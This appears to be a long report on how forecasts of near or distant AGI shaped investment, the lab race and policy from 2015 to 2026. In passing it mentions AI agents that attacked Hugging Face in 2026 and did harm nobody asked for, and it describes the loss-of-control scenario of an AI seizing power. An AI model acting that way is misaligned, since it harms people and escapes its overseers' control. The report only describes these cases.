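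Outsiders can't usually see these records. The public learned about Superalignment's missing computing power only because former insiders and anonymous sources described it. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access. They could compare its safety budget and staffing with its public promises, if their agreements let them publish what they find.

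## Have claims of imminent AGI sped up the race to build it?

The delays of 2026 followed a decade in which the labs mostly tried to get ahead of each other. Critics blame some of the labs' speed on people who keep telling investors and governments that AGI is almost here. They have a good case for OpenAI's early years, when the company had no product and its founders raised money partly on the prospect of AGI within ten years. Their case is weaker for the much larger sums that followed ChatGPT, because by then the companies had customers. Governments have repeated the claims, but there is little evidence that the claims led them to spend money.

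### From a forecast to a race

The argument that these claims have sped up the race starts with the reward for building AGI first, which looks more valuable when people say that AGI is near and powerful. A nearer date raises that value even if nothing else changes. For an investor who wants a return of 10% a year, a certain payment of $100 billion in 30 years is worth about $5.7 billion today, while the same payment in 10 years is worth about $38.6 billion, nearly seven times as much.

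The more valuable AGI seems, the more investors it attracts. It also attracts governments if they think it could decide wars. A lab that would like another year of safety testing may skip it if a rival could finish in six months, and the rival may hurry for the same reason. Claims that AGI is near can have this effect even if they are false, as long as enough competitors believe them or think the others do.

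Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it could encourage people to neglect safety, make countries less willing to cooperate, and start a real race.

Claims that AGI is near can also have the opposite effect. In 2026, Dario Amodei used one to argue for slowing down. Companies also often race without such forecasts, as phone makers do every year. To show that claims about AGI sped up the race, critics need evidence that the claims changed particular decisions.

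### Fear of Google and the founding of OpenAI

The best records are emails made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's replies, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and a month later he described its mission as creating the first general AI, with safety as a priority. Musk, who had given $10 million to safety research that January, agreed.

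Musk told a similar story in court in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he traced OpenAI's founding to an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours their own species. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that there was "no counterbalance". He had a legal interest in this account because he was accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. The jury rejected his case in May (Tabios, 2026). The 2015 emails between Altman and Musk are better evidence because they were written before the two men's legal dispute.

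Fear that a rival would build AGI first is therefore a documented cause of OpenAI's founding. But Altman mentioned no date and cited nobody else's forecast, so the founding can't be traced to a public claim that AGI was near.

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in the subject, helped DeepMind find funding when few investors took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had spent much of his career warning that AGI could kill everyone. This counts as a documented effect of a risk warning, since a founder named the cause. But Altman was writing more than seven years after OpenAI's founding, he may have enjoyed the irony of crediting one of his harshest critics, and his 2015 emails to Musk don't mention Yudkowsky.

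Dates became more important once OpenAI existed and needed money.

| Date | Writer | Expectation | Request or decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman | People will develop AI whatever anyone does; no date | Start a lab to get there before Google |
| February 2016 | Musk | DeepMind's chance of success will probably pass 10% within two or three years | Pay more to recruit the best researchers |
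| July 2017 | Ilya Sutskever | Enough computing power for AGI in as little as four years, and the right algorithm two to four years after that | Expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, and from 55 staff to 200 by 2020 |
| January 2018 | Greg Brockman | Reputable people can be convinced that AGI could arrive within ten years | Raise money from them for a major expansion |

The emails also show competitors reacting to each other. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Musk gave the non-profit less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million, according to a company post described by Fortune (2024). In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told Brockman to raise OpenAI's pay offers. The following year he sent Brockman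 and Sutskever an article about China's plans for AI, calling it perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a plan to add a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually a government project.

Brockman's January 2018 email to Musk contains the clearest link between investment and a claim that AGI is near. He wrote that he and Sutskever could "convince reputable people that AGI can really happen in the next ≤10 years". He said those people were willing to donate and had a "very large appetite" for investing. The pitch was private. Brockman was also describing his own fundraising success, but he was writing at the time to someone who could question him.

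Some investors had other motives. In March 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI, told Musk that four or five large companies seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons", which suggests they wanted to use whatever OpenAI built. OpenAI also needed more money whether AGI was near or not. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, estimated that DeepMind spent about $250 million on operations in 2016, not counting computing. He didn't think OpenAI's funding could grow enough to compete.

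### An essay, a hedge fund and a Manhattan Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired from its Superalignment team that April, made a much more public case for a race. *Situational Awareness*, his 165-page series of essays, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms were multiplying its effect by about the same factor, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. He expected further gains from turning chatbots into agents that could work by themselves.

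Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student, and he predicted another jump of that size by 2027. He argued that AGI systems could then automate AI research and fit a decade of progress into a year or less. He expected the US government to have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that, without better security, American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

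Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund at the same time. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Graham Duncan, an experienced investor who put his own money into the fund, said he found the essay "provocative". Another investor was struck by Aschenbrenner's argument that AGI would affect the economy so much that only the largest public markets could take full advantage of it. It is therefore reasonably well documented that the essay helped the fund attract money.

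Its effect on AGI development is much less clear. The fund mainly trades in public companies, such as chipmakers and power suppliers. When it buys existing shares, the money goes to the previous owners, not the companies. Heavy buying can raise a company's share price and make it cheaper for the company to raise new funds, but $1.5 billion is very little compared with the hundreds of billions that technology companies spend each year. Aschenbrenner can't have told the labs much that was new, either. An AI governance expert told Fortune that he had packaged what was already "common wisdom inside frontier AI labs".

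The essay may have mattered more in Washington, where policymakers and security officials passed it around. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, worried that people who wanted to speed up AI would use it even if Aschenbrenner didn't share their aims. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement complained that talk of a "race to AGI" becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy, much as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned.

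Five months after the essay appeared, a commission that advises Congress called for such a race. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating. All 12 members approved the report.

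Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that it was critical for the United States to get there first. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time. The proposal is thus a documented effect of a widespread expectation that companies were heading for AGI. Kuiken didn't credit Aschenbrenner, so any influence from the essay is at most a timed effect.

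Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article in an AI newsletter, looked for evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, had told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections recommending that the United States race to build it. China's 2017 AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030 and an industry worth about $190 billion in today's money, which looks more like ordinary industrial policy. The article compares Helberg's claim with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians said the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

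The comparison may be unfair, because the commission also received classified briefings and could have had evidence it couldn't publish. But Kuiken's public argument didn't depend on it. If a country should always assume that its rival may be secretly ahead, it will always have a reason to race. In a comment reprinted with the article, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked what the United States would do after winning. A lead of a year might solve very little, because China would know by then that AGI was possible and would have strong reasons to build its own.

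In December 2025, Congress enacted something much smaller than the commission had proposed. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes the proposal for a Pentagon committee to study the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) records its passage into law. The committee must also analyse the risks of AI, and its report is due by the end of January 2027. A month before the law passed, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission. In his order, published in the Federal Register, he compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI for scientific research. Neither step is a crash programme to build AGI, and at most their timing suggests that the commission's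 proposal influenced them.

### Stargate and the European budget

On 21 January 2025, Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, told the press conference that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) quote him and conclude that promises of AGI motivate the project.

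Son's remark is some evidence of what he hoped for, but it can't have caused a deal that the partners had already made. He also had a reason to make the project sound historic. Earlier claims by Altman or others may have persuaded him to invest, but he didn't mention them in the remark. At best, then, only the timing links Stargate to claims of imminent AGI. The data centres can also run ChatGPT for paying customers, so the partners could have wanted many of them without expecting AGI. The investors' financial forecasts would be better evidence, particularly if they showed that the project needed AGI to recover its costs.

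The record is much clearer for Ursula von der Leyen. In May 2025 the Commission president said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that they now expected it "already next year" (von der Leyen 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). She used this to argue for a more flexible budget, since the EU commits 90% of its money in advance and nobody could predict where innovation would lead.

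Researchers asked the European Commission for the basis of its president's forecast. According to the letter scientists then sent her, reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the Commission disclosed after a lengthy process that she had relied on statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The letter described their statements as marketing driven by profit and ideology. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that more than 70 AI scientists asked her to retract the forecast, examine companies' claims carefully and seek impartial evidence. The National (2025) adds that they thought she was helping to inflate a speculative bubble and weakening the Commission's ability to regulate the same companies.

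Von der Leyen's speech is a documented effect of claims that AGI is near, made by people who sell AI or the chips it runs on. It would be fair to criticize her for relying on them even if the forecast proved accurate, because she had no independent way to check it. The speech's effect on the budget is harder to find, because she also cited floods, war, energy prices and trade disputes, and her argument for flexibility would have worked without AI.

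*AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) argues that the claims had already entered policy. It quotes the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expects the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and notes that the EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The paper also lists the costs of the Commission's own generative AI project, which is due to cost about €7 million over three years and uses cloud contracts that cost nearly €200 million from 2020 to 2024. These costs are weaker evidence, because officials can use a chatbot without believing in AGI and most of the cloud money was spent before the speech.

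### Public money and accountability

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that is critical of the technology industry, thinks claims that AGI is near do harm even when no single decision depends on them. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because almost any present harm looks small beside a technology that might solve everything. For example, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has played down AI's harm to the climate by arguing that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. The institute argues that such claims give governments an excuse to ignore the harms of existing systems. It adds that nurses who object to a particular use of AI in their hospital may lose influence to engineers if people treat every system as a step towards AGI.

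Hanna and Bender write that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the US House of Representatives passed in May 2025. They don't quote any legislator who gave that reason. The Senate later removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

The AI Now Institute makes the same complaint about risk warnings. Describing AI as powerful enough to destroy humanity may advertise it to investors and persuade Washington that China must not get it first. Altman's remark about Yudkowsky is the best evidence for this. However, the 2023 extinction statement helped bring about the British institute that tests the companies' models, which made the companies slightly more accountable.

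The institute's historical example is the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on it, hoping for new military technology and fearing that Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed to meet its own goals. It shows that hopes for a technology and fear of a rival can attract public money, but that the money doesn't necessarily speed up the technology.

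Critics sometimes add that claims of imminent AGI are false. Tech Policy Press's *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025) cites a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is from early 2025, before much of the recent progress. The question was also about methods rather than dates, so a researcher could doubt current methods and still expect AGI soon from new ones. The critics' case doesn't depend on the claims being false, because even a correct forecast could divert public money and distract governments from existing harms.

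### How much would revenue and progress explain?

Defenders of the industry can reply that the money would have come without claims of imminent AGI. After ChatGPT, investors could see people paying for AI and measure how much each new model had improved. People had talked about AGI for years before private funding for generative AI jumped in 2023, so the new products explain the timing better than those claims do. Even Aschenbrenner expected rapidly growing revenue to help draw trillions of dollars into chips, data centres and power. A company as short of computing power as OpenAI was in September 2026 would want more data centres whatever it believed about AGI.

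This reply works well for Stargate, but much less well for OpenAI between 2015 and 2018. It had nothing to sell then, so revenue can't explain why people gave it money. Technical progress explains part of the funding. Sutskever based his 2017 forecast on faster hardware, and Brockman could point to systems that beat people at Go and at the video game Dota 2. But someone still had to persuade investors that a program that won games might lead to AGI within a decade, and Brockman said he and Sutskever could.

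The sums OpenAI raised before ChatGPT were tiny compared with the $500 billion Stargate project, but they kept the lab alive. Claims that AGI is near may therefore have affected the pace of AI more when they helped a small lab attract investors than when Masayoshi Son repeated them at Stargate's announcement. The size of that effect depends on what Google would have done without competition from OpenAI. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, so Google could have built something similar. But it had not offered the public a comparable chatbot when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and announced one about ten weeks later.

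## What have claims that AGI is far off done to policy?

The effects of claims that AGI is far off are harder to trace than those of warnings, because the most likely effect is that a government does nothing, and officials seldom write down why they did nothing. The clearest case is from October 2016, when the White House accepted that AGI was decades away and advised that fears of superintelligence should have little impact on policy. Politicians who later resisted AI laws mostly gave other reasons. When California's governor vetoed a safety bill in 2024, he wrote that AI was improving at an impressive pace. President Trump justified his 2025 order against state AI laws by citing competition with rival countries and the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules.

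### Overpopulation on Mars

In early 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the fullest version of his Mars comparison in an interview available on Jezebel as *The case against killer robots*. Overpopulation might one day kill people on Mars, he said, but nobody could productively work on it yet. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and he didn't know how to work on that either.

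Ng claimed both that dangerous AI was distant and that early research on it would be useless. The second claim matters more to a funder, because even a distant danger can deserve money now if the research helps. Holden Karnofsky, who quoted Ng in 2016, had by then changed his mind about whether early research was useful.

When Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, he said he had no objection to other people forming committees to study superintelligence, as long as he wasn't on them (Fortune, 2016). He didn't ask governments to ignore the subject, but he expected robots to take people's jobs and thought that deserved more concern. The comparison gave people a quick way to dismiss worries about superintelligence, but there is no good evidence that it changed a government's decision.

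A panel of 17 experts went further that September in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). This was the first report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford University project that plans to review AI every five years for a century. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes a later passage by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, who found it surprising that people in his own field would call such machines impossible.

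The panel had little reason to take a position on what was possible, because its task was to describe AI in a typical North American city up to 2030, and it left out military uses. It expected gradual change because each application of AI took years of specialised research. It also feared that public suspicion could slow AI down or drive it underground, and so hold back work on making it safe.

The panel still wanted governments to act. It asked them to hire people who understood AI, so that officials wouldn't have to take the industry's word about a product. It wanted lawmakers to clarify hacking and copyright laws that might stop outsiders from examining companies' systems. It also called for more public and private funding for research on AI's effects on society. None of this depended on AGI being near, and later AI safety campaigners asked for some of the same things.

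### The White House report of 2016

On 12 October 2016 the Obama administration published a National Science and Technology Council report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Two of the president's science and technology advisers wrote in the cover letter that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that AGI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

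Officials recorded this claim that AGI is far off alongside the policy it supported. Their stated reason for the policy, however, was that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. They said it should address the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI and fund research on more distant ones.

The evidence the officials cited gave weak support to their forecast that AGI was very unlikely within 20 years. In one survey they cited, half the researchers gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2040. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had reported a median estimate of 10% by 2022 from the same survey. A straight line between those two points gives about 41% by 2036, which is hard to describe as very unlikely. The officials called such predictions highly uncertain and cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten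 years ahead were rarely better than coin tosses, but that was also a reason to distrust their own forecast.

Karnofsky had used the same 20-year period in May 2016, when he put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more. Even someone who accepted that figure could call the event unlikely. Yet he made AI one of his organisation's main priorities, while the White House chose not to base policy on the long-term danger. They disagreed less about the date than about how to respond to a small chance of a huge change.

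The White House's dismissal was only partial. The officials asked a federal committee to track progress in AI and report regularly to senior leaders, to watch other countries, and to get companies to say when important milestones were close. They warned that competition could make the labs more secretive and progress harder to follow. Researchers had suggested three signs that AGI might be approaching:

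- One system can do a wide range of loosely defined tasks, as a robot would if it matched a person at all routine housework.
- A single method works on problems that used to need several.
- A system can carry what it has learned over to new tasks, for example from translating English into Spanish to translating Chinese into French or writing Russian poetry.

A companion research plan from NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, likewise put AGI decades away. But its passage on long-term safety and "value-alignment" called for research on AI systems that could rewrite their own software. It proposed developing methods to confine a system during testing, check that it still followed its designers' original goals, and learn what its users valued.

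The plan quoted the Future of Life Institute's 2015 research priorities, and both documents cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, had spoken at one of the White House workshops. The warnings and research of the previous two years had therefore reached federal planners, even though they thought AGI was far off. MIRI called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), however, the AI researcher Bill Hibbard objected to a comparison between AI and mobile computing. He suspected that officials knew the comparison was too weak but didn't want to alarm people.

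The officials said the same policies would suit either case, but they didn't say how much to spend on them. An official who expected AGI in ten years might have chosen the same policies but asked for much more money, much sooner. The federal government spent an estimated $1.2 billion on unclassified AI research in 2016. One per cent of that, $12 million, would have been nearly twice what Sebastian Farquhar estimated the whole AI safety field spent that year. The officials recommended long-term research but set no share of spending for it, and the administration left office three months later.

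### California's SB 1047

By 2024 politicians were debating binding rules, so a claim that AGI was far off could do more damage to a specific proposal. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. Developers would have had to guard against catastrophic misuse and be able to shut down models under their control. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports that the bill passed the State Assembly by 49 votes to 15. Elon Musk supported it, while Nancy Pelosi objected that it would harm innovation.

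Some opponents said the danger was remote or imaginary. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, objected that it focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected visible problems such as misinformation and discrimination. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to do the things he worried about, such as attacking the electric grid or building chemical weapons, and that this was "not science fiction at all". Those harms don't require AGI, so much of his case would hold even if AGI was far off.

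Ng also opposed the bill, arguing that lawmakers should regulate particular uses of AI instead of a general-purpose technology. He no longer relied on his Mars comparison.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The reasons he gave in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) overlapped much more with some of the opponents' arguments than with others.

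| Opponents' argument | Newsom's veto message |
|---|---|
| The catastrophic risk is illusory or hypothetical (LeCun, Lofgren) | Rejected: he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe |
| The law should depend on how people use AI (Ng) | Accepted: the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting |
| The bill would harm innovation (Pelosi) | Accepted as a possible cost |

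Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out large, expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be equally dangerous. He wrote that AI's capabilities "continue to scale at an impressive pace", which is nearly the opposite of claiming that AGI is far off. According to The Decoder, he also wanted rules to be based on evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that he enlisted experts to help the state write the rules.

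Newsom's veto message was a public justification, and he may have had other motives. Twelve days earlier, he had told a technology conference that he was weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones and couldn't solve everything, which sounds more like Lofgren's argument. According to Fisher and Severini, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate hearing the same day that people discussing policy often treated AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the big companies pursued it seriously. If that dismissiveness was widespread, it could have made a veto easier even if no opponent had persuaded Newsom that AGI was distant.

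Newsom's later conduct suggests that the burden on companies mattered more to him than the size threshold. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills on catastrophic risk from the largest models, which used the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. It required large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but dropped the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and outside audits.

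### "Effectively proven wrong"

OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025, and many users were disappointed. Fortune (2025) described the launch as one of the biggest reasons people in the industry suddenly stopped talking about AGI. On 9 August, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

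Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints Sacks's argument in full. He said that people who feared AI had expected the leading model to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and each model was developing its own strengths. Models also still needed detailed instructions and people to check their work. He called both AGI and predictions of mass unemployment overhyped, but added that the situation could change.

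The close competition he cited counts against the idea that a single company had already begun to pull away, but it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because five companies could reach it within months of one another. Krishnan's stronger statement had even less support, since one disappointing product can't show that AGI is more than ten years off. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argued that progress was still rapid and that OpenAI had given the GPT-5 name to too small an improvement. It predicted that policymakers would accept the story of a slowdown and feel less need to prepare.

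### The fight over state laws

The launch of GPT-5 can't have started the campaign for pre-emption, in which supporters wanted federal rules to override state AI laws. The House of Representatives had passed its ten-year ban on state regulation in May 2025, more than two months before the launch. Supporters of the ban, such as Senator Ted Cruz, mainly argued that conflicting state laws would burden companies and help China. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender blamed claims that AGI was near for motivating the ban. Politicians can use either forecast to oppose regulation, calling it a threat to a historic race if AGI is near or an overreaction to science fiction if it is far.

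Sacks didn't mention state laws in his August post. When the campaign revived that autumn, its supporters talked about other dangers. Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential* says Republicans feared that Democratic states' laws against algorithmic discrimination would force companies to build political bias into their models, which a single national standard would prevent. Dismissing existential risk made that argument easier to make, but the complaint about biased models would still apply if AGI were a year away.

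Trump signed his order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. The reasons it gives do not depend on when AGI will arrive: America is in a race with its adversaries, 50 different sets of rules are hard to comply with (especially for start-ups), some states require ideological bias, and some regulate beyond their borders.

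Sacks had a direct role in the policy, because the order made him jointly responsible for drafting a federal law to override state laws. His low opinion of AGI forecasts may have made him more comfortable with removing state safety rules before Congress had replaced them. At most, the timing suggests this link, since the order came four months after his August post and doesn't include the post's argument.

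By then Sacks was arguing more about motives and competition than about when AGI would arrive. In November he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it (Fortune, 2025), and by January he was warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026).

States also kept passing AI safety laws despite claims that progress was slowing. Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks after Sacks's post, and New York's governor signed a similar law within days of Trump's order.

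### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the sceptics' best case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. It doesn't depend on GPT-5, which launched four months later. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI and that it will change society over decades. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

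Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing better AI methods from developing useful products, and both from adoption by people and organisations, which is slow. A model can improve in months while a hospital takes years to change how it works. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. In fields where mistakes can kill, Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and caution to slow adoption further. A high score on a bar exam also shows little about whether a model can do a lawyer's job reliably.

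Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the usual story about loss of control, in which a highly capable AI pursues the wrong goal and seizes power to achieve it. They argue that companies wouldn't give a system enough power to do that before it had proved reliable in less important work, where serious flaws should show up. They expect many people's jobs to become supervising AI. They also think nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to base drastic policies on an estimate.

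The policies they favour are about resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. They want governments to:

- pay for research on AI's risks and monitor how people use it
- collect reports of failures and protect whistleblowers
- hire technical experts
- strengthen defences outside the model, such as the security of software that attackers might target

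"AI as Normal Technology" opposes efforts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. It argues that such limits would be hard to enforce without intrusive surveillance and would leave everyone dependent on a few companies whose failures could spread widely.

Much of this list would also suit someone who expects AGI soon. SB 53 includes incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and the 2016 White House officials had asked for expertise and monitoring. The disagreement is over licensing, limits on open models and pauses, which make sense only if the danger could arrive faster than society can adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore gives little support for overriding state safety laws without replacing them.

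Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest where AI can harm people who haven't chosen to adopt it. A hospital that refuses to adopt an unreliable system can still be the target of a cyberattack. They would answer, correctly, that defenders can use AI too, but a defender has to patch every machine, and an attacker may need only one that was missed.

### The far claims in 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the figure had been about an hour, on an easier set of tasks. Progress didn't stall after GPT-5, and Krishnan's statement that the idea of imminent AGI had been proved wrong now looks premature at best.

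Sacks was right that competition would stay close. Amodei still thought in 2026 that the leading American labs were rarely more than a few months apart. But Sacks had treated self-improvement as a failed prediction, and by November 2026 Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research enough to cross one of its own safety thresholds. Several companies seem able to approach self-improvement without any of them getting far ahead of the others.

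Ng's timeline of hundreds of years looks far too long. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did harm that nobody had asked for, even though they weren't evil. His claim that nobody could usefully work on the problem was proved wrong much sooner, when Amodei and his colleagues published a list of practical experiments the year after the Mars interview.

The Stanford panel was right that AI posed no imminent threat in 2016. It was wrong to expect each application to need years of specialised work, because a single model can now write software, translate and prove theorems. It overestimated progress on self-driving cars, which it expected to become commonplace soon but which are still rare in most cities.

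The White House's 20-year forecast runs until 2036, and whether AGI has already arrived depends on the definition. Language models have arguably shown two of the three signs that researchers gave the officials. One method now does work that used to need many, and the models carry skills from one language or task to another. The third sign, a robot that can do all the housework, has not yet appeared. Officials who had kept checking for these signs, as the report advised, would have had good reason to reconsider the forecast by 2023.

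Narayanan and Kapoor's case has held up best, partly because it concerns adoption more than capability. The economist Jason Furman told a White House workshop in 2016 that his biggest worry about AI was not having enough of it. In November 2026, he wrote that the signs of productivity gains from AI were still "debatable and not large". Slow gains fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, but they are less reassuring about cyberattacks, which can spread long before most businesses have worked out how to use AI.

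## What followed the warnings by AI company staff in September 2026?

In September 2026 a researcher who had just left Anthropic said publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and colleagues who still worked there backed him. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action, and within four, the heads of three rival labs had called for slower development. By 4 December none of the main bills had become law. The warnings changed what politicians talked about and gave them new arguments for regulation. It is harder to show that the warnings led to the bills, because Congress was already working on some of them before the resignation.

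### "AGI has arrived"

Early that month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, called this the beginning of "the AGI era". He said people might look back on the period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived". Both men had a commercial interest in such claims, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

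The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra with tests researchers had proposed over the years. Whether Astra counted as AGI depended heavily on the test. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, and the system must work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had warned that even a near-perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI. On another test, AutomationBench, OpenAI reported a score of only 41.4%. Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to ten varied tasks he had proposed with Miles Brundage, and said a system should manage at least eight.

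Brockman and Huang had claimed that AGI was already here, but politicians reacted much more strongly to a warning that came out at about the same time.

### A resignation and the replies to it

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on pretraining at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes his most repeated claim, that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade is out. He added that the fear was not a marketing stunt, and that executives toned it down for the press.

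Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

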